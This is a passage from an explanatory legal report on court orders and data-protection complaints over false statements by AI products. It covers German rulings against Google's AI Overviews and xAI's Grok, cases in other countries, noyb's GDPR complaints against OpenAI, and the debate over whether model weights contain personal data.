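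Opposing lawyers will challenge the wording of the questions. Google told the Delaware court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) uses his earlier suit against Meta as its example of prompts becoming evidence, since the user's words shape the output. This is another reason to keep complete conversations and to report the results of leading questions separately. Runs that produced no accusation belong in the file too, because the other side will ask about them.

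In both the Keene and Starbuck cases, the judges could not tell which disclaimers users had seen. A recording of the whole screen, including text that appears only after a click, would show which disclaimers appeared in the auditor's own sessions. It should cover both phones and computers, because the layout may differ.

To give the company notice, a complaint should quote the false sentence, include the question that produced it, and enclose proof that it is false. Sending the complaint through the official form and to the legal department makes it harder for the company to say that the wrong people received it. The auditor can then use the same repeat tests that check a correction to show whether the claim continued, if answers that make the same accusation in different words are grouped. Twenty more answers that mention a life sentence in Butner would help Keene far more than twenty unrelated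 errors about his career. If the accusation becomes rarer but does not disappear, the company can use the same figures to show that it tried to fix the problem.

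## Court orders and data-protection complaints outside the United States

In Germany, a person or company that wants to stop a false statement does not have to show that anyone was careless or knew it was false. Two German publishers used this rule against Google over an AI Overview and won an order from the Regional Court Munich I on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case number 26 O 869/26).

### The Munich case

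The first publisher has twelve imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes mainly on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A second search on 26 January produced a similar answer.

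The two Overviews linked the publishers to unrelated firms. They also stated that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed for telephone calls that never took place, and changed names to avoid identification. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishers. These were identity errors, much like the one that attributed another man's conviction to Jeffery Battle.

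Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" when a user typed the shop's name, so Google would have struggled to argue, as it did against Robby Starbuck, that a hostile user had provoked the answer.

The publishers complained repeatedly:

- On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter, with a copy by email, demanding a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed to an online form. The publishers then used the form.
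- On 10 February another search still produced an Overview with much the same content.
- On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The Overviews changed before the judgment, and one then included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that appeared in similar contexts.

### Why the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

German courts distinguish between someone who makes an unlawful statement and someone who only helps spread it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, put search engines in the second group. It reasoned that people need search engines to use the web, and that no search engine could check every page it lists. A search engine therefore has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation.

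Google asked for the same treatment. The Munich court refused, for three reasons that the marketing news site PPC Land also sets out:

1. **The Overview had its own wording and structure.** It answered the question with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised victims what to do. None of the linked pages had organized the material in this way. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the result.
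2. **It made claims that no linked page contained.** No page connected the publishers to the other firms or accused them of frequent name changes. The court gave this reason the most weight.
3. **The publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy.** They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue.

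The court added that people can use the web without AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make it searchable. Google can also compare an Overview with the linked pages without contacting their owners. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it provided no evidence.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, questions the first reason. Search engines have long ranked, organized and summarized material automatically, and the firm doubts that putting the result into natural language should automatically make it the provider's own statement. That objection has little force against the second reason, because ranking and summarizing don't explain an accusation that was in none of the sources.

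The first reason matters more when a product accurately repeats a false page. Some of the milder accusations, such as unanswered letters, may have come from customer reviews, but the court held Google responsible for these too because the Overview had rephrased them. In the United States, a Section 230 defence should be strongest when the product has copied the error from its source, but under the Munich court's reasoning the source of the error matters much less.

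Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It compared users with people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German press law already protects. The Overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so most users had no reason to check it. The court also noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

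A court could view an Overview with a prominent warning differently. The Overview in this case had a three-dot menu that opened an explanation of the source, and the court did not discuss what difference a clear warning beside the text would have made.

The ruling also does not settle whether Google is liable before anyone complains. The court considered whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It rejected Google's view that the duty covers only obvious violations. The safest course for a company that is the subject of a false Overview is to complain first and keep proof.

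### What the publishers had to prove

The court sorted each statement into fact or opinion, because German law protects opinions more strongly.

| Statement about the publishers | Type | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They run scams or are known for dubious practices | Opinion | Banned | It rested on a false link to other firms |
| They have links to those firms | Fact | Banned | A sworn statement denied it, and Google had no contrary evidence |
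| They lure customers into unwanted subscriptions | Opinion | Banned | The customer reviews did not support it |
| The first publisher bills for calls that never took place | Fact | Banned | It came from the article about another business |
| They demand money already paid, change names, withhold digital content and ignore letters | Fact | Banned | Google could not show that these claims were true |
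| They work with a particular debt collector | Fact | Not banned | The publishers did not show that it was false |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Opinion | Not banned | Neither Overview contained it |

The publishers lost on the debt-collection claim because they had the burden of proof and their sworn statement did not cover the point. German law shifts that burden to the person who made a factual claim when the claim seriously damages a reputation, but working with a debt collector is not shameful enough to trigger that rule. The last claim in the table was at most a conclusion readers might draw, and the court would not ban readers' opinions.

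When an AI system falsely accuses a firm of fraud, a German court may require the AI company to prove that a fraud case exists. This relieves auditors of one of their hardest tasks, because a firm often cannot prove that there is no such case anywhere. Google submitted negative reviews from several rating sites, but the court gave them little weight because such sites do not check whether their reviews are true.

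The court also gave Google's interest in free speech less weight than it would give a human speaker's. It said the opinion was the result of an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, and it treated AI search mainly as a commercial activity.

Google disputed that the Overviews had appeared, but the court accepted the publishers' evidence, which consisted of emails with copies attached and a printout of a whole page of search results. The court did not require the publishers to produce a customer who had read the accusations, whereas an American libel plaintiff has to show that someone else received them.

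### The penalty and the appeal

The first publisher won on eight of its ten statements and the second on seven of its nine. If Google repeats the statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or its managers face up to six months in custody. The ruling did not fine Google for the original Overviews. Any fine would go to the state, and a court would first have to find Google at fault for the breach. The publishers received no damages, which German courts do not award in this kind of urgent proceeding. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

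The disputed text had disappeared by the time of the judgment, but the court still saw a danger that it would return, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the same accusations again. This conclusion was sensible, given how much answers vary from one attempt to the next. The publishers would now have another reason to search periodically, since a dated copy of a recurring accusation could support a request for a fine.

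The order is not limited to Germany. The court relied on the European rules under which member states recognize each other's judgments.

On 12 June 2026, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) and Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have followed. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Under German procedure, urgent cases like this one cannot continue to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, so that court could rule on these publishers' claims only if one side started full proceedings.

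### Other German rulings

The Frankfurt Regional Court had considered a complaint about an allegedly false AI Overview eight months earlier, on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, plastic surgeons objected to an answer about penis enlargement. One sentence seemed to say that surgeons cut through the hidden part of the penis, when they actually loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. The surgeons feared this would put patients off.

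The applicants relied on competition law, which forbids a dominant company to obstruct other businesses unfairly. The judges thought it "entirely possible" that a false Overview could obstruct a business this way. They also doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over the output. But they dismissed the application because bullet points further down explained the operation correctly and the answer as a whole was "ultimately not false".

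The surgeons were also not the subject of the Overview, which described a procedure and named none of them. The case is therefore of little help in understanding false accusations. It does show that an auditor who splits an answer into separate claims should also keep the whole text, because a claim that is false when read alone may not persuade a judge if the next sentence corrects it.

On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an order about a statement by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own account on the social network X, where on 6 August it replied to a user with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

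In LG Hamburg (2025), the court treated the claim as false because the company had to prove it and offered no evidence when given the chance to respond. The court banned the statement, with the same maximum fine of €250,000. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies xAI as the company that must make sure Grok does not repeat the claim.

The court saw no reason to treat the post differently because an AI had written it. Grok had described its own statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. The operator had also made the statement its own by presenting it on its account. A product's description of itself can count against its operator, as it did here, or in its favour, as OpenAI's warnings did in the Walters case.

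That last point limits how far the order reaches. Grok's reply was a public post that stayed online, where anyone could read the same words, while a private chat produces a new answer each time, often for a single reader. The reasoning about factual claims would probably apply to a private chat too, but the reasoning about presenting a post on a public account fits it less well. It is also unclear whether the order is final.

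On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described AI Overviews very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, listed cheap imitations of the company's brands. Some of the requests asked for "fragrance twins" of a named perfume. The court rejected the claims, holding that Google did not control the content of the summaries and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's material.

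Grünecker sees the two decisions as markedly different views of a search engine's role. They conflict over how much control Google has, but they concern different legal questions. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, a narrower test than whether it made a false statement. The perfume company also did not claim that the summaries invented anything, since websites did compare the imitations with the originals. It expressly declined to argue that Google failed to act after a complaint. The Berlin ruling therefore helps Google on the question of control, but gives it little help when a summary makes an accusation that appears in none of the sources.

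Giovanni Vetrugno, an auditor who teaches private law in Milan, believes that German courts are converging on liability. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, he adds a judgment of 12 May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. That court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore rule on the Hamm case before it rules on any case about reputation. Vetrugno does not discuss Berlin, so the courts appear to agree more than they do. Of the rulings he lists, only those from Munich and Hamburg applied the law that protects an organization's reputation.

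### Cases in other countries

Outside Germany and the United States, there are few rulings on what an AI product said about a named person or organization.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim, made public in January 2026, that was brought by a chatbot user rather than by the subject of a false statement. He had asked about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise for its provider, and that the provider is liable only if it was at fault. It found that the company had taken reasonable care and that the user had not shown any harm. If Chinese courts apply the same test to claims about reputation, a person falsely accused by a chatbot there would have to prove fault, as in the United States.

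In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft after its news portal MSN showed his photograph beside a story about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. The story came from BNN Breaking, a website that used AI to produce articles. The case concerns a published news page, so it might not settle who is responsible for a chatbot's answer to one user.

Brian Hood's threatened suit in Australia produced no ruling. In Canada, an AI Overview wrongly described the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, apparently because it confused him with another man of the same surname. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert in December 2025 and later apologized. Most people named in false answers cannot provide evidence of damage as clear as a cancelled booking.

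### What European data-protection law offers

People in the European Union have another route through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. It governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, and a false statement about someone counts. Several of its rules bear on false answers:

- **Accuracy (Article 5).** Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
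- **Access (Article 15).** A person can ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from.
- **Rectification (Article 16).** A person can have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- **Erasure (Article 17).** A person can have data deleted in certain cases, for example if the company processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

Someone who gets no satisfactory reply can complain to a national data-protection authority free of charge, or go to court. The authority can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Only a court can award compensation, which may cover distress as well as financial loss.

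Companies cannot use these rights because the GDPR protects only natural persons (human beings). For this reason, LG München I refused to apply it to the two publishers and relied instead on a German right that protects a company's reputation. The people behind a company keep their own rights. If a chatbot says that Anna Reyes, the founder of Brackwater Joinery, committed fraud, she has a claim under the GDPR, but the firm has none if the chatbot says the same about it.

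### noyb's two complaints

noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, has tested these rules against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The error was harmless compared with a false accusation, but it made a good test because a birth date is either right or wrong.

According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block certain data from answers to prompts containing the person's name only by also blocking other information about them. noyb also complained that OpenAI's response to the access request did not disclose what data it had processed about the person or where the data came from. noyb argued that a company may not use a system to produce information about people if the system cannot meet the legal requirements.

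The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for ChatGPT in Europe. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

That month, noyb filed its second complaint, with the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Those details made the false story more harmful because people who knew him could recognize him.

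noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust the model so that it would not produce such results, and pay a fine. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since made the product more accurate. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

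Both arguments have gaps. Web search does not change what a model produces when no search runs, so an auditor would have to ask about Holmen many times with search switched off. noyb's one recorded answer shows that the output was inaccurate, but it is weak evidence that the model stores the accusation. ChatGPT may have invented it on the spot, in which case asking again might have produced a different crime or none.

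Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over its use of personal data for training and the information it gave people about that use. The fine was not for a false statement about a particular person. OpenAI challenged it in court.

### Whether a model contains personal data

noyb's second complaint depends partly on a question that divides European authorities. If a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, contain personal data, a person can demand a change to the model itself. If they do not, the person can make demands only about what the product outputs.

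Hamburg's data-protection authority took the second position in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, which by themselves identify nobody. It acknowledged that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but doubted that this makes the weights personal data, partly because such attacks can take disproportionate effort. On this view, the GDPR does not cover merely storing a model. People can still demand access, correction or erasure where a product's inputs and outputs concern them.

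The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, disagreed in an opinion of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must examine each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model
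2. that someone could obtain such data through ordinary questions, whether deliberately or not.

The authority must consider every method that somebody might reasonably use. The European Data Protection Board accepts that an authority could, in some cases, order the deletion of a whole model if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The measurements by Staufer and colleagues fit the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than the Hamburg authority's view, because GPT-4o gave mostly correct birth dates for famous people but few correct facts about the work and education of ordinary volunteers. A model can therefore contain retrievable information about some people and almost none about others. The Hamburg authority could reply that a correct answer does not prove that the weights hold a record of anyone, but a person whose birth date the model reliably gives is unlikely to be convinced.

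Neither position fits an invented accusation well. The EDPB's test concerns personal data from training, and no training text is known to have called Holmen a murderer. The accusation may have existed only as a probability that certain words would follow his name, until ChatGPT wrote it as a statement about him. Both authorities would apply the GDPR to that output, but they differ over whether Holmen could demand more than a filter. No provider has shown that it can reliably correct a single fact in a large commercial model without side effects.

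### What each route can achieve

| Route | Who can use it | Possible result | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| German court order | People, companies and associations | A ban on repeating the statement, with fines for breaches | Orders against Google and xAI |
| US defamation suit | People and companies | Mainly damages | A settlement with Meta, but no award in the suits described here |
| GDPR complaint to an authority | Living people | An order to correct or erase data, and a fine paid to the state | No published decision on noyb's two complaints |
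| GDPR claim in court | Living people | Compensation and a court order | None in the cases described here |

The German route has also been the fastest. Campact got its order 48 days after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs 115 days after their lawyers first wrote to Google. noyb's first complaint was still open after almost a year. Filing a complaint is free, but a German claimant needs a lawyer and pays part of the costs if some of the claims fail.

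Germany's advantage depends on whether the person wants the accusations stopped or corrected. The Munich order bars Google from repeating certain accusations but does not require it to say they were false. The closest thing to a correction was the later Overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm, and no court had ordered Google to display it.
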